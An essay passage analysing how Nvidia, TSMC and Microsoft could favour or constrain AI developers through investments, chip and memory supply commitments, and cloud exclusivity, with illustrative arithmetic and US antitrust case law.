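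Little public information about the program has emerged since. Nvidia has kept making large financial commitments, and Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported that those to suppliers and customers together reached $540 billion in November. That total is a poor guide to the program's health because the latest jump came mainly from orders for memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*.

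The fall in rental prices at the end of November will test the idea behind the program. Backstops cost Nvidia almost nothing while every neocloud is renting out all its servers. If unsold servers become common, Nvidia will have to rent back chips it sold, and it will then have computing power to hand out or leave idle.

### A data center lease for Anthropic

Within days of the reported pause, news came of a much larger deal that didn't fit the preference for small tenants. Anthropic agreed to pay Lambda $35 billion for cloud computing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Strikes $35 Billion Cloud Deal as Nvidia Deepens AI Infrastructure Role* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The capacity is in a data center that Hut 8, a bitcoin mining and data center company, is building in Nueces County, Texas. Nvidia holds the lease on the building.

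Nvidia therefore has four roles in one transaction: it supplies the chips, owns part of Lambda, owns part of Anthropic and rents the building from Hut 8. If Lambda ran into trouble, Nvidia would presumably still owe Hut 8 the rent and would need to find someone else to use the space.

In principle, the lease gives Nvidia some power over Anthropic, because a leaseholder can create problems for whoever occupies the building. How much power depends on the contracts, which are private. But Nvidia's largest reported investment in a model developer is in OpenAI, and Nvidia was taking on the rent for a data center that would serve Anthropic, a close competitor, which it would be unlikely to do if it were trying to help OpenAI win.

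Nvidia also had a reason to please Anthropic in particular. Huang told Patel that Anthropic accounted for all the growth in Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. He was surely exaggerating, but his claim identifies Anthropic as the customer whose return would hurt Nvidia's competitors most. Nvidia seems to have treated Anthropic better because Anthropic could buy chips elsewhere.

### When favoritism would pay

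Whether Nvidia would gain from favoring one developer can be partly worked out with arithmetic. The figures below are made up for illustration.

Suppose Nvidia stops selling to a developer that buys $20 billion of chips a year. At a 70 percent margin, Nvidia loses $14 billion of profit in a year. It owns 3 percent of the developer's competitor, the favorite, so it collects three cents of every dollar that favoritism adds to the favorite's value. To break even on one year of lost sales, the favorite must gain:

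$20 billion × 0.70 ÷ 0.03 ≈ $467 billion

If the favorite was worth $1 trillion beforehand, Nvidia's refusal to supply one competitor would have to raise the favorite's value by almost half. That is a lot to expect, particularly if the favorite has several other competitors who would pick up some of the business that competitor lost.

The assumptions are reasonable for a company like Nvidia, though they slightly overstate the incentive for favoritism. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter that ended in October 2026, which would raise the threshold to about $499 billion. Its revenue that quarter was $115.8 billion, so a customer spending $20 billion a year would account for only about 4 percent of sales. But some customers are much bigger. Godoy noted that two unnamed buyers provided 23 and 16 percent of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter of 2025.

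Other assumptions move the answer a long way:

| Situation | Nvidia's lost profit | Effective stake | Gain needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $14 billion | 3% | $467 billion |
| Nvidia owns 10% of the favorite | $14 billion | 10% | $140 billion |
| Nvidia owns all of the favorite | $14 billion | 100% | $14 billion |
| Shortage: others buy 90% of the refused chips | $1.4 billion | 3% | $47 billion |
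| The customer stays away for three years | $42 billion | 3% | $1,400 billion |
| Nvidia also owns 1% of the refused developer | $14 billion | 2% | $700 billion |
| Nvidia delivers one quarter's order three months late | $0.07 billion | 3% | $2.3 billion |

In practice, a shortage does the most to make it worthwhile for Nvidia to favor some developers over others. When Nvidia has more orders than chips, it can refuse one developer and sell most of the same chips to the next in line, so it loses only the sales it can't replace. If it could resell every chip at the same price, favoritism would cost it nothing and any gain would justify it. Allensworth's worry was therefore more serious during the shortages of 2023 and 2025 than by the end of November 2026, when some servers stood empty.

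A larger stake lowers the threshold in proportion. Siegler once imagined that, if the original plan went ahead, Nvidia and the investment company SoftBank would together own about a quarter of OpenAI in the early 2030s. Nvidia settled for investing $30 billion, which kept its stake much smaller. It may be moving toward outright ownership of another developer. In October 2026 it was in talks to take over Reflection AI, which makes open models, or to invest more in it, according to The Next Web's *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). If Nvidia bought Reflection, it would be selling chips to its own subsidiary's competitors.

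Owning shares in both developers raises the threshold. The 1 percent row assumes that the refused developer loses as much value as the favorite gains, so a loss of 1 percent partly offsets Nvidia's gain of 3 percent. With equal stakes in the two, Nvidia would gain nothing on its shares from favoritism and would lose the chip sales. Huang's policy of investing in every leading developer therefore protects those developers from one another, which is close to what Hanson expected of cross-ownership in 2008, but it does not protect a developer in which Nvidia holds no shares.

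The outcome also depends on whether the refused developer can get chips elsewhere. If it can rent TPUs from Google, it loses a few months and perhaps some efficiency, so the favorite gains little. Nvidia would also lose the customer for years, since a developer that has rewritten its software for another chip has less reason to come back. A developer with no other source might have to stop training large models. The favorite could then gain enormously, and the cost to Nvidia would depend on whether other buyers wanted the chips.

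The last row is the most troubling. Without refusing any order, Nvidia could deliver a $5 billion quarterly order three months late and still collect the same $3.5 billion profit. At 8 percent annual interest, the delay would cost it about $70 million, which a $2.3 billion gain for the favorite would be enough to offset. The delay could matter a great deal if the two developers were only three months apart. Late deliveries also have many innocent explanations, such as a memory shortage or an unfinished data center.

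These sums leave out some of what Nvidia would lose by refusing to supply a developer. Other developers would notice and start buying from AMD, Google or Amazon as insurance. The refusal would also damage Nvidia's reputation for dependability, which Huang says he values more than the higher prices he could charge. A quiet delay would carry much less of this risk.

### American law on refusing to sell

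Shishene Jing, a lawyer who used to work at the US Federal Trade Commission, examined the legal side in a 2026 article for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. Jing found no public evidence that Nvidia had favored the companies it partly owns in allocation, priority or price. Jing discloses owning Nvidia stock and having done three months of confidential work for a GPU seller.

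A company in the United States may generally choose its customers. The exception is Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids a firm to gain or keep a monopoly by improper means. (Jing's article refers to the Clayton Act, a different antitrust law.) Two Supreme Court cases show how far the exception reaches.

In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), a company that ran three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, had for years sold a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and then refused to sell its tickets to the smaller company even at full retail price. The court upheld a verdict against it. The company had given up profitable business, and the best explanation was that it wanted to damage a competitor.

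In *Trinko* (2004), a customer of one of Verizon's competitors complained that Verizon was filling those competitors' orders late or not at all. Verizon had a legal duty to let other telephone companies use its network in New York. The Supreme Court rejected the antitrust claim. It described *Aspen Skiing* as close to the limit of what the law covers, and was skeptical of having judges set the terms on which a monopolist must deal with others. As Jing reads the case, a plaintiff now has to show that the monopolist gave up profitable business solely to harm competitors.

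That test would be hard to meet against Nvidia in a shortage, because Nvidia could turn down one developer and sell the chips to another at the same price without sacrificing any profit. Late delivery, the form of favoritism that costs Nvidia the least, closely resembles the behavior that the court declined to punish in *Trinko*.

The developers would also face the difficulty that both cases concerned a monopolist that refused to deal with its own competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly buy Nvidia's chips rather than compete with them, and Nvidia owns only small stakes in their competitors. A court might doubt that a firm with a 3 percent stake in one developer was trying to monopolize the market for AI models. The developers' argument would be easier to make if Nvidia owned a developer such as Reflection outright.

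Jing goes further and argues that Nvidia's duty to its shareholders would require it to favor the companies it owns. This seems too strong, because American law gives directors wide discretion over how to run a business, and shareholders lose money if a refusal costs $14 billion a year and brings in less.

Nvidia's staff were probably right to worry more about the July program. Telling a buyer whom it may supply restricts resale, and courts weigh the harm such restrictions do to competition against their benefits. Nvidia could argue that it was protecting money it had put at risk and helping small firms get computing power. A cloud company or an excluded developer could show the court a written condition, which the victim of a late delivery usually can't.

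### Groq and the open investigations

Nvidia can also weaken its customers' position by removing their alternatives. On December 24, 2025, it announced a deal with Groq, a startup whose chips run trained AI models quickly and with little energy. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other senior staff. It didn't buy the company, and other firms may still license the technology. Press reports put the deal's price at about $20 billion.

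Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal argued in a letter to Huang that Nvidia had taken over Groq in all but name (Senator Warren's office, 2026). They wrote that Groq's technology would be worth less to everyone else once the people who could improve it worked for Nvidia. They also pointed to the deal's effect on OpenAI, which had been discussing Groq's chips as an alternative to Nvidia's for some tasks. Those talks ended after the deal, and OpenAI later agreed to buy from Nvidia three gigawatts of capacity for running models.

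The loss of Groq matters because, in the arithmetic above, a customer with another supplier is hard to harm. OpenAI still had other options, including AMD. But Nvidia could buy off several such startups with one quarter's profit, and each deal would leave developers with fewer alternative suppliers.

The Justice Department opened an inquiry soon after the Groq deal was announced and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information. According to *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026), the department wants to know whether Nvidia chose a license over a purchase to avoid the review a merger would have required. Federal rules allow officials to look past the form of a deal if the parties chose it to avoid review. The department would still have to show that Nvidia had in effect taken control of Groq, which is difficult because the license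 is non-exclusive. Fines are possible, but an order to undo the deal is unlikely. Nvidia's spokesperson called the deal an example of the American system rewarding entrepreneurs and helping consumers.

The department also has an older, broader investigation of Nvidia, which began under President Biden. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that it covers Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips, including whether it pressured buyers. That month, officials were also asking about Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. No regulator had opened an inquiry into the July program when The Next Web covered it in August, though an investigation of how Nvidia sells chips could easily include it.

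The broader investigation was still open in mid-November, with no sign of criminal charges against Nvidia or Huang, according to the Chinese news site DoNews, which summarized reporting by Semafor. It is separate from the subpoenas described in *DOJ serves Nvidia subpoenas related to alleged Chinese spy's data center company* (McGreevy, Gibson and Spunt, 2026), which concern illegal exports of chips rather than favoring one American developer over another. Nvidia isn't the target of those subpoenas, according to the article's source.

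France's competition authority said in July 2026 that its own antitrust investigation into Nvidia was almost complete, which brings the company closer to a formal decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*).

The Justice Department has the power to demand Nvidia's records of when each developer ordered chips, when Nvidia promised to deliver them and when it did. Jing and other outside observers can't get these records, which would show whether the companies Nvidia partly owns received their chips sooner than others that ordered at the same time.

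## TSMC and the factories behind every AI chip

A developer that Nvidia treated badly could buy AMD's GPUs, or rent Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. It would no longer have to wait in Nvidia's queue, but it would still depend on TSMC, which makes all of those chips as well as Nvidia's. The table shows who designs and who manufactures the main processor in each family, for versions on sale or in use in 2026.

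| Chip | Designer | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell and Rubin GPUs | Nvidia | TSMC |
| Instinct GPUs | AMD | TSMC |
| TPU | Google, with Broadcom and MediaTek | TSMC |
| Trainium | Amazon, with Marvell and Alchip | TSMC |
| Maia | Microsoft | TSMC |
| MTIA | Meta, with Broadcom | TSMC |
| Groq 3 | Nvidia, from Groq's technology | Samsung |
| Ascend | Huawei | mainly SMIC |

Broadcom and other design partners turn a customer's chip design into one a factory can produce, so TSMC receives much of Google's demand as orders from Broadcom.

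Huawei is an exception because American rules forced TSMC to drop it as a customer. Groq is another, because Samsung makes its chips. They keep a model's data in fast memory on the processor itself, so they need no HBM. They can run trained models but aren't meant for training new ones. Groq was one of the few designers that had avoided both TSMC and the HBM shortage, and since the December 2025 deal Nvidia has sold chips based on its technology. NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) reported that the new version was in full production that August.

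### Why TSMC serves every designer

Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987 to manufacture other companies' chip designs, when most chip companies still ran their own factories. TSMC sells no chips of its own, and its annual reports present this as a guarantee that it never competes with its customers. This matters because designers have to show TSMC their plans long before their chips go on sale, and AMD, for example, would be unlikely to do that if TSMC sold its own GPU.

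TSMC also has a commercial reason to stay neutral. An advanced factory costs tens of billions of dollars and loses money when it stands idle. Nobody knows whether GPUs or TPUs will sell better in 2029, but TSMC gets paid either way if it makes both. If Nvidia became its only large AI customer, Nvidia could dictate prices. TSMC also has no reported stake in any frontier developer, so it lacks the motive for favoritism that Allensworth worried Nvidia had.

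TSMC does not necessarily treat all chip designers alike. A foundry can be neutral about which designer wins and still give most of its capacity to the customers that place the largest orders earliest.

### Forecasts, deposits and a missing contract

A new chip factory takes two or three years to build, so TSMC has to decide how big to make it before its customers know what they will sell. In January 2026 its chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that he was nervous about spending more than $50 billion on new capacity that year. He had spent months checking demand, questioning not only the chip designers but also the cloud companies that buy from them. They buy Nvidia's chips and also design their own, so Wei could confirm total demand without guessing whose chips would sell best.

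Huang described the same process from the customer's side when he talked to Patel in April 2026. Some of Nvidia's commitments to suppliers are written orders, and others are implicit. Huang tells the suppliers' chief executives how large he expects the industry to become, and they invest on that basis. He said they do this for Nvidia and not for others because they know Nvidia can buy what they make and sell it on. He also said he doesn't need to persuade ASML to build more lithography machines, because ASML will do so if TSMC is convinced.

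Google and Amazon can make that kind of forecast believable because they are their own first customers. A small chip designer can't, so a startup with a better chip but no buyers would probably find that nobody had built the capacity to manufacture it.

Customers can also prepay to secure capacity, as some did with TSMC during the 2021 chip shortage. Nvidia now does this with other suppliers. Kress said its agreements extend to the end of the decade (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*).

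Nvidia's relationship with TSMC seems looser. Huang has said that the two companies have no legal contract, even though they have done business for nearly thirty years. He probably meant that no overall agreement governs the relationship, since Nvidia's reported purchase commitments include orders to foundries, so something must be in writing. If so, Nvidia may have no enforceable right to a fixed share of TSMC's capacity, and no clause that keeps Google or AMD out. But an informal understanding is harder than a contract for a smaller customer or a regulator to inspect.

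TSMC says little about how it divides capacity. In Nvidia's press release of November 17, 2026, the TSMC executive Kevin Zhang said that working closely with Nvidia lets TSMC plan for future technology and prepare its factories for Nvidia's new products. This suggests that Nvidia has early access to TSMC's planners, though any large customer probably gets some, and a supplier is unlikely to criticize a customer in that customer's press release.

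### Less room for phone chips to give way

Until recently, TSMC could make more AI chips by making fewer phone and computer chips. Patel quoted estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI would take 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer production in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. Nvidia, the largest customer for that process, uses it for its Vera Rubin generation of chips.

If total 3-nanometer capacity stayed the same, raising AI chips' share from 60 to 86 percent would let their production grow by 43 percent. Taking the remaining 14 percent would add only about 16 percent more. After that, one AI chip designer could get more capacity only if TSMC built more or another AI chip designer got less.

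### Packaging and memory

Finished processors still need packaging. TSMC's main method, called CoWoS, works roughly like this:

1. TSMC makes a thin layer of silicon, the interposer, with very fine wiring.
2. It mounts the processor and the stacks of HBM side by side on the interposer.
3. It attaches the whole assembly to a substrate, a small board that connects it to the rest of the computer.
4. Testers check the finished unit, which is expensive to throw away if any part of it fails.

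For about two years, packaging was the bottleneck in AI chip production. TSMC doesn't publish how much packaging capacity each customer gets, so outsiders rely on analysts' estimates. In July 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia would take about 60 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2026, Broadcom about 15 percent and AMD about 11 percent. It expected more than half of Broadcom's share to go to Google's TPUs and most of the rest to chips for Meta. Since then, Google has found large outside customers for TPUs, so Broadcom's share may well be higher now.

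Huang told Patel that the packaging shortage had largely passed. The industry had doubled capacity several times, and TSMC was now expanding packaging in step with processor production. He expected no bottleneck of this kind to last more than two or three years. But Nvidia has since spent billions on additional packaging, so it evidently doesn't expect supply to stay sufficient without further investment.

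By August 2026, memory was the tighter limit. Micron estimates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes about three times as much silicon as the same amount of ordinary memory, so making it uses up factory space quickly. Chip designers who buy HBM may also still depend on TSMC for part of it, because SK Hynix has TSMC make the bottom layer of its newest stacks.

On the August earnings call, Kress described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said the AI boom was a large part of the cause. Nvidia expected its gross margin to fall from 75 percent to 71 or 72 percent, then recover slightly once its own price increases took effect. The company is profitable enough to tolerate that loss. The memory shortage was a bigger problem because it kept Nvidia from meeting all its customers' demand.

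### What Nvidia has reserved

Nvidia responded by ordering far ahead. Its supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the three months to late July 2026, according to the trade publication Manufacturing Dive. Most of that money was for long-term memory contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to the Korean news agency Yonhap (정 (2026), *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"*). That July, Nvidia also announced a partnership with SK Hynix's parent group that included long-term supply of HBM4, the newest kind of high-bandwidth memory, for Vera Rubin (Lilly (2026), *NVIDIA Secures SK Hynix HBM Memory In $500B AI Infrastructure Deal*).

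By November, supply commitments appear to have made up $390 billion of the $540 billion total that Shilov reported. Tom's Hardware, which had put the total at $530 billion two days earlier, called the total "financial guarantees", which is misleading because most of the money is for parts. It also said supply commitments had risen by almost $250 billion in a single quarter, but based on the published totals, a rise of that size seems to have taken about two quarters.

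Nvidia has made smaller deals for other stages of production. In October 2026 it announced agreements with six suppliers, which Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, describes as covering almost every stage, with the new capacity arriving in 2027 and 2028. The six were Amkor and SPIL, which do packaging; Ibiden, Unimicron and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, which make substrates; and the testing company KYEC. In November it announced further expansions at Kinsus and SPIL, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners to Support AI Infrastructure Buildout*, which reprints Nvidia's release. The table also includes Nvidia's agreements with Amkor, which date from July and October:

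| Supplier | What it will add | Nvidia's part | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinsus | More than 3.5 times its present substrate capacity for Nvidia | Multiyear agreement | Production from late 2027, full capacity targeted for the third quarter of 2028 |
| SPIL | New packaging lines in Taiwan | Multibillion-dollar funding | By mid-2029 |
| Amkor | Packaging in Arizona and South Korea | Agreements worth nearly $3 billion, including prepayments | No date given |

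### More supply, or a larger share of it

Whether these deals hurt other chip designers depends on what the suppliers would have done without the deals. Suppose a packaging industry can finish 100 units a year.

| | Nvidia | All others | Others' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Nvidia pays for 40 new units | 100 | 40 | 29% |
| Nvidia reserves 20 existing units | 80 | 20 | 20% |

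When Nvidia pays for new production lines, no other buyer loses units it already had. A developer that relies on TPUs still falls behind one that relies on GPUs, because more GPUs are now available. But if the suppliers had already planned to build 20 of the 40 new units for Google, then Google and the other buyers would have 40 units when they could have had 60.

The packaging and substrate deals look mostly like expansion. They involve new production lines, and Nvidia is paying for some of them in advance, which it would hardly need to do if the suppliers were going to build them anyway. Huang also told Patel that Nvidia had licensed its patents on optical connections to suppliers to keep that technology open. By November Nvidia had raised its growth forecast from 70 to about 75 percent, so more supply was coming, though the forecast doesn't show whether it was new or taken from others.

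Nvidia's release describes the additional capacity at Kinsus and SPIL as "dedicated to NVIDIA", so AMD can't use it without Nvidia's consent, even if Nvidia's orders fall. Tom's Hardware goes further and says that Nvidia's purchasing effectively denies its rivals enough capacity at TSMC and elsewhere. That claim is hard to check because neither TSMC nor its customers publish who asked for capacity and failed to get it.

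The claim is strongest for memory. Kress said that the largest part of the supply commitments falls in the first three years, and new memory factories take about as long to build as other chip factories. Until they open, HBM that goes to Nvidia is unavailable to Google and Amazon. Long contracts also give the memory makers a reason to build more, and Kress said Nvidia was working with all three to increase capacity. The same contract can therefore take memory from rivals in 2027 and add to everyone's supply in 2029, but the 2027 effect matters more to a developer that is six months behind.

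Nvidia hasn't cornered the memory market, though. Martin estimates that Nvidia itself was turning away more than $100 billion of demand, which means memory makers weren't supplying all the memory it wanted. Like TSMC, they have reason to avoid depending on one buyer.

When Patel asked whether the commitments were Nvidia's real protection against competitors, Huang called them something "that is hard for someone else to do". *Nvidia underwrites its own demand* (Liang, 2026) summarizes a related argument by the investor Gavin Baker that Nvidia's financing strategy may be harder to copy than its chips.

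American courts would probably not object to the buying alone. In *Weyerhaeuser* (2007), a sawmill complained that a larger competitor had overpaid for logs to deprive it of supply. The Supreme Court held that such a plaintiff must show that higher costs led the buyer to sell its own product at a loss, and that the buyer was likely to recover the loss later. Nvidia, with a gross margin of about 75 percent, is far from selling at a loss.

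### Which developers would feel it

A shortage of TPUs would mainly affect Google and Anthropic. Patel said that Gemini and Claude, arguably two of the three best models at the time, had been trained on TPUs. Anthropic could replace some of the missing TPUs with Nvidia chips, which Nvidia is eager to sell it. Anthropic would lose some bargaining power and perhaps a few months, but it would still have access to computing power. Google would lose more because it also sells TPUs.

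An analyst pointed out on the August call that OpenAI and Anthropic are both designing their own chips. OpenAI had just compared its chip, Jalapeño, with Nvidia's Blackwell. Huang replied that many such chips only run finished models for a single service, and that both companies would keep using Nvidia's chips for a long time. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a new chip designer does start at a disadvantage, because it needs factory space, packaging and probably HBM, and has no past orders to support its forecast.

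The commitments also help the developers that buy from Nvidia, because they make it more expensive for Nvidia to refuse a customer. In the earlier example, refusing a customer that spent $20 billion a year cost Nvidia $14 billion, because it saved the $6 billion it would have spent on making the chips. If Nvidia has already promised to buy the parts and can't use them for anyone else, it saves nothing and loses the full $20 billion. The favored developer's value would then have to rise by about $667 billion to make up for the loss, instead of $467 billion. This applies only when chips are plentiful, because in a shortage another customer would buy them, and Nvidia's large orders would give it more chips to allocate.

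### Looking for another manufacturer

Samsung is the most obvious alternative to TSMC. It makes processors and HBM and does advanced packaging, so in principle it could produce a whole accelerator by itself. By July 2026 Anthropic was in talks with Samsung about manufacturing a custom AI chip, according to The Information. Tesla had already signed a $16.5 billion contract in 2025 for Samsung to make its AI chips in Texas.

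A deal with Samsung would spare Anthropic the wait for TSMC's capacity, but Anthropic would still be competing with Nvidia for memory, because Samsung is one of the three companies that have sold Nvidia large amounts of HBM years in advance. Samsung could reserve some HBM for a customer that also used its factories, which may be part of the deal's appeal. Samsung would still need ASML's machines to make the chips. Switching foundries is also slow, because each has its own design rules and engineers have to rework much of a chip to move it.

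Intel is the other candidate. It has advanced factories in the United States and badly needs outside customers for them. Nvidia bought about 4 percent of Intel for $5 billion in September 2025 as part of an agreement to develop chips together, but the agreement didn't commit Nvidia to using Intel's factories. The stake is too small for Nvidia to stop Intel from making a rival's accelerator, and Intel would be unlikely to turn such a customer away.

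## How Microsoft went from OpenAI's only host to one of several

TSMC makes chips for nearly every designer, and Nvidia has invested in most of the leading developers. Microsoft did something different. From 2019 it backed one outside developer, OpenAI, with money, discounted computing power and a supercomputer reserved for OpenAI's use. OpenAI in turn agreed to rent from no other cloud company. The two companies have since loosened that arrangement in stages:

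| Date | Where OpenAI could get computing power | What Microsoft got or kept |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Only Azure, Microsoft's cloud | First choice as the partner to sell OpenAI's technology |
| January 2023 | Only Azure, for research and products alike | The same exclusivity, after a third investment |
| January 2025 | Elsewhere, if Microsoft declined to supply new capacity | Exclusive hosting of OpenAI's API |
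| October 2025 | Anywhere | A further $250 billion of Azure spending and a stake of about 27 percent |
| April 2026 | Anywhere, and OpenAI could sell every product on any cloud | Non-exclusive model rights through 2032, and a capped share of revenue through 2030 |

OpenAI's API lets other companies' software use its models. The API matters to a cloud company because businesses that want the models have to become the cloud company's customers.

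### The bargain

OpenAI needed money for computing power. OpenAI (2019) explained that building a product was the obvious way to cover its costs, but would have meant changing its focus. Instead, it took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft and planned to license some of its own technology. Microsoft (2019) announced that OpenAI would move its existing services to Azure.

Changing clouds took a long time. OpenAI's public code contained signs that the move was still under way in December 2020, 17 months later, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff study of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic.

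In May 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer built exclusively for OpenAI and said it was among the five most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputers. Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI (2023) said it trained all its models on Azure supercomputers.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. He said Microsoft couldn't build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so it diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams to OpenAI, GeekWire reported. As a supplier, Microsoft therefore favored OpenAI over its own AI developers.

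In an April 2022 email, Nadella wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer, and the operating system turned out to be the better business. For protection, Microsoft had the right to use OpenAI's models and much of the technology behind them. After OpenAI's board briefly fired Sam Altman in 2023, Nadella also had some say in who joined the new board. He objected to two candidates because of their ties to competitors, though he testified that OpenAI could have ignored him.

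Microsoft's early 2023 planning documents show that it aimed for a return of $92 billion on its investment of about $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). It also received 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue, according to heise online's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership* (April 2026).

Microsoft's contractual rights to OpenAI's models also gave a potential competitor access to OpenAI's work, because Microsoft develops AI too. Even if OpenAI was ahead of Google, it could hardly stay as far ahead of Microsoft unless Microsoft chose not to compete.

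### An investment that comes back as rent

Much of the money in these partnerships returned to the investor, because the developer committed to spending a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud. The FTC staff called this circular spending.

Some invented numbers show why this appeals to a cloud company. Suppose it invests $10 billion in a developer, which promises to spend $8 billion on the company's cloud. The company buys $6 billion of servers to do the work. (The example ignores electricity and other running costs.)

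| Outcome | Investment | Servers | Rent received | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer spends everything it promised | $10bn | $6bn | $8bn | $8bn |
| The developer fails halfway, and others rent the servers | $10bn | $6bn | $8bn | $8bn |
| The developer fails halfway, and the servers stand idle | $10bn | $6bn | $4bn | $12bn |

As with Nvidia's investments, the cloud company gets its shares at a discount, here $2 billion. If the developer fails, the shares are worthless in both cases, but the cloud company loses $4 billion less if it can find new tenants. One company in the FTC study noted in an internal document that it could resell the equipment or use it itself if its partner ran out of money, which was a safer assumption in 2023 than in late November 2026.

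One company told the press that its investment and its cloud contract were separate decisions made by separate teams, but FTC staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One list of reasons for a partnership began with the large cloud commitment it would bring.

The developers got cheaper computing as well as cash. Google publicly offered about 56 percent off some GPU services to customers who committed to three years, and the staff found that some partners' discounts were significantly larger than certain advertised ones. The staff couldn't tell whether other big customers had privately negotiated equally good terms. If they hadn't, a developer without a cloud partner was paying more for the same servers.

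### Who went without

The staff's main worry about inputs was that a cloud company might limit the computing power it rents to its partner's competitors. They also worried that spending commitments and exclusivity would keep developers from switching clouds and make it harder for smaller clouds to win large customers.

Their best evidence comes from internal documents, although they blacked out the companies' names. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it couldn't serve a growing number of startups that needed short bursts of GPU time but couldn't sign long contracts. Another document contains a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce GPUs, and that this encouraged hoarding.

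Two of the FTC's commissioners voted to publish the report but objected to the part about possible harms. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called that part speculation based on a quick study of three partnerships and advised readers to skip it. The staff had written that judging the effect on competition was beyond the report's scope.

Ferguson is right that nothing in the published documents shows a cloud company turning a developer away to protect its partner. But a small developer that needs servers next month could be shut out unintentionally if a partner reserved most of them years in advance.

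Microsoft had a strong motive to favor OpenAI. In the earlier Nvidia example, a supplier with a 3 percent stake needed the favored developer's value to rise by $467 billion to make up for refusing a customer. With Microsoft's 27 percent stake in OpenAI, a rise of about $52 billion would be enough, even without counting its share of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft also rented computing power to Inflection, but it had invested in Inflection too, so this is weak evidence of neutrality.

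### Whether exclusivity produced a lead

OpenAI was ahead of other developers when its hosting arrangement with Microsoft was strictest. Vipra and Korinek called OpenAI the clear market leader in mid-2023 because of GPT-4's technology and ChatGPT's commercial success. They also judged that Google's PaLM 2 came close to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March.

Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. Each company reported better results than GPT-4's on most of the standard tests it used. Measured by announcement dates, GPT-4's lead lasted nine to twelve months. This measure is rough because developers hold finished models back for different lengths of time and choose which test results to publish.

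Microsoft's support probably helped create that lead. Nadella testified that nobody else had been willing to fund OpenAI. Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million and a report that Microsoft spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer to train and run OpenAI's models. They thought costs on this scale were high but wouldn't keep competitors out for long.

Google already had its own chips and data centers, and Anthropic had backing from Google and later Amazon. Microsoft could therefore reserve its best machine for OpenAI without depriving either company of anything it needed. If Azure had been the only large cloud, the same favoritism could have left OpenAI with no serious competitor.

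The reserved supercomputer gave OpenAI computing power that its competitors couldn't rent, but the exclusive contract stopped it from using other cloud providers, as its competitors could. That restriction mattered little while Microsoft could supply everything OpenAI wanted, but by July 2024 Microsoft was telling investors that it was short of AI capacity. In October, The Information reported that OpenAI's leaders were complaining that Microsoft wasn't supplying servers fast enough.

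By then, exclusivity was holding back OpenAI, the leading developer. It could raise billions of dollars but could rent computing capacity only from Microsoft, which didn't have enough, while Anthropic could rent from both Google and Amazon. The shortage continued after the exclusivity terms were loosened, because new data centers take time to build. In February 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had run out of GPUs and would have to release GPT-4.5 to its paying users in stages.

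### How the exclusivity ended

The first exception came in June 2024, when OpenAI started using Oracle's data centers. The companies presented this as an extension of Azure, so Microsoft formally remained the only host.

In January 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers. The same day, Microsoft (2025) gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal, which meant OpenAI had to offer Microsoft any new capacity before going to another supplier. Microsoft had also approved OpenAI's plans to build more capacity of its own, mainly for research and training.

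A right of first refusal is less restrictive than exclusivity, but it still gives competing cloud companies less reason to prepare detailed offers, because Microsoft can take the business. It also lets Microsoft learn what OpenAI is planning.

Relations got worse that year. According to Jing, OpenAI threatened antitrust action over cloud spending requirements that it considered too restrictive. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 only that OpenAI's executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior. The FTC staff had published their concerns about such contracts five months earlier, so the threat was at least believable. But OpenAI also wanted Microsoft's support for its conversion into a more conventional company, which gave Microsoft a strong bargaining position.

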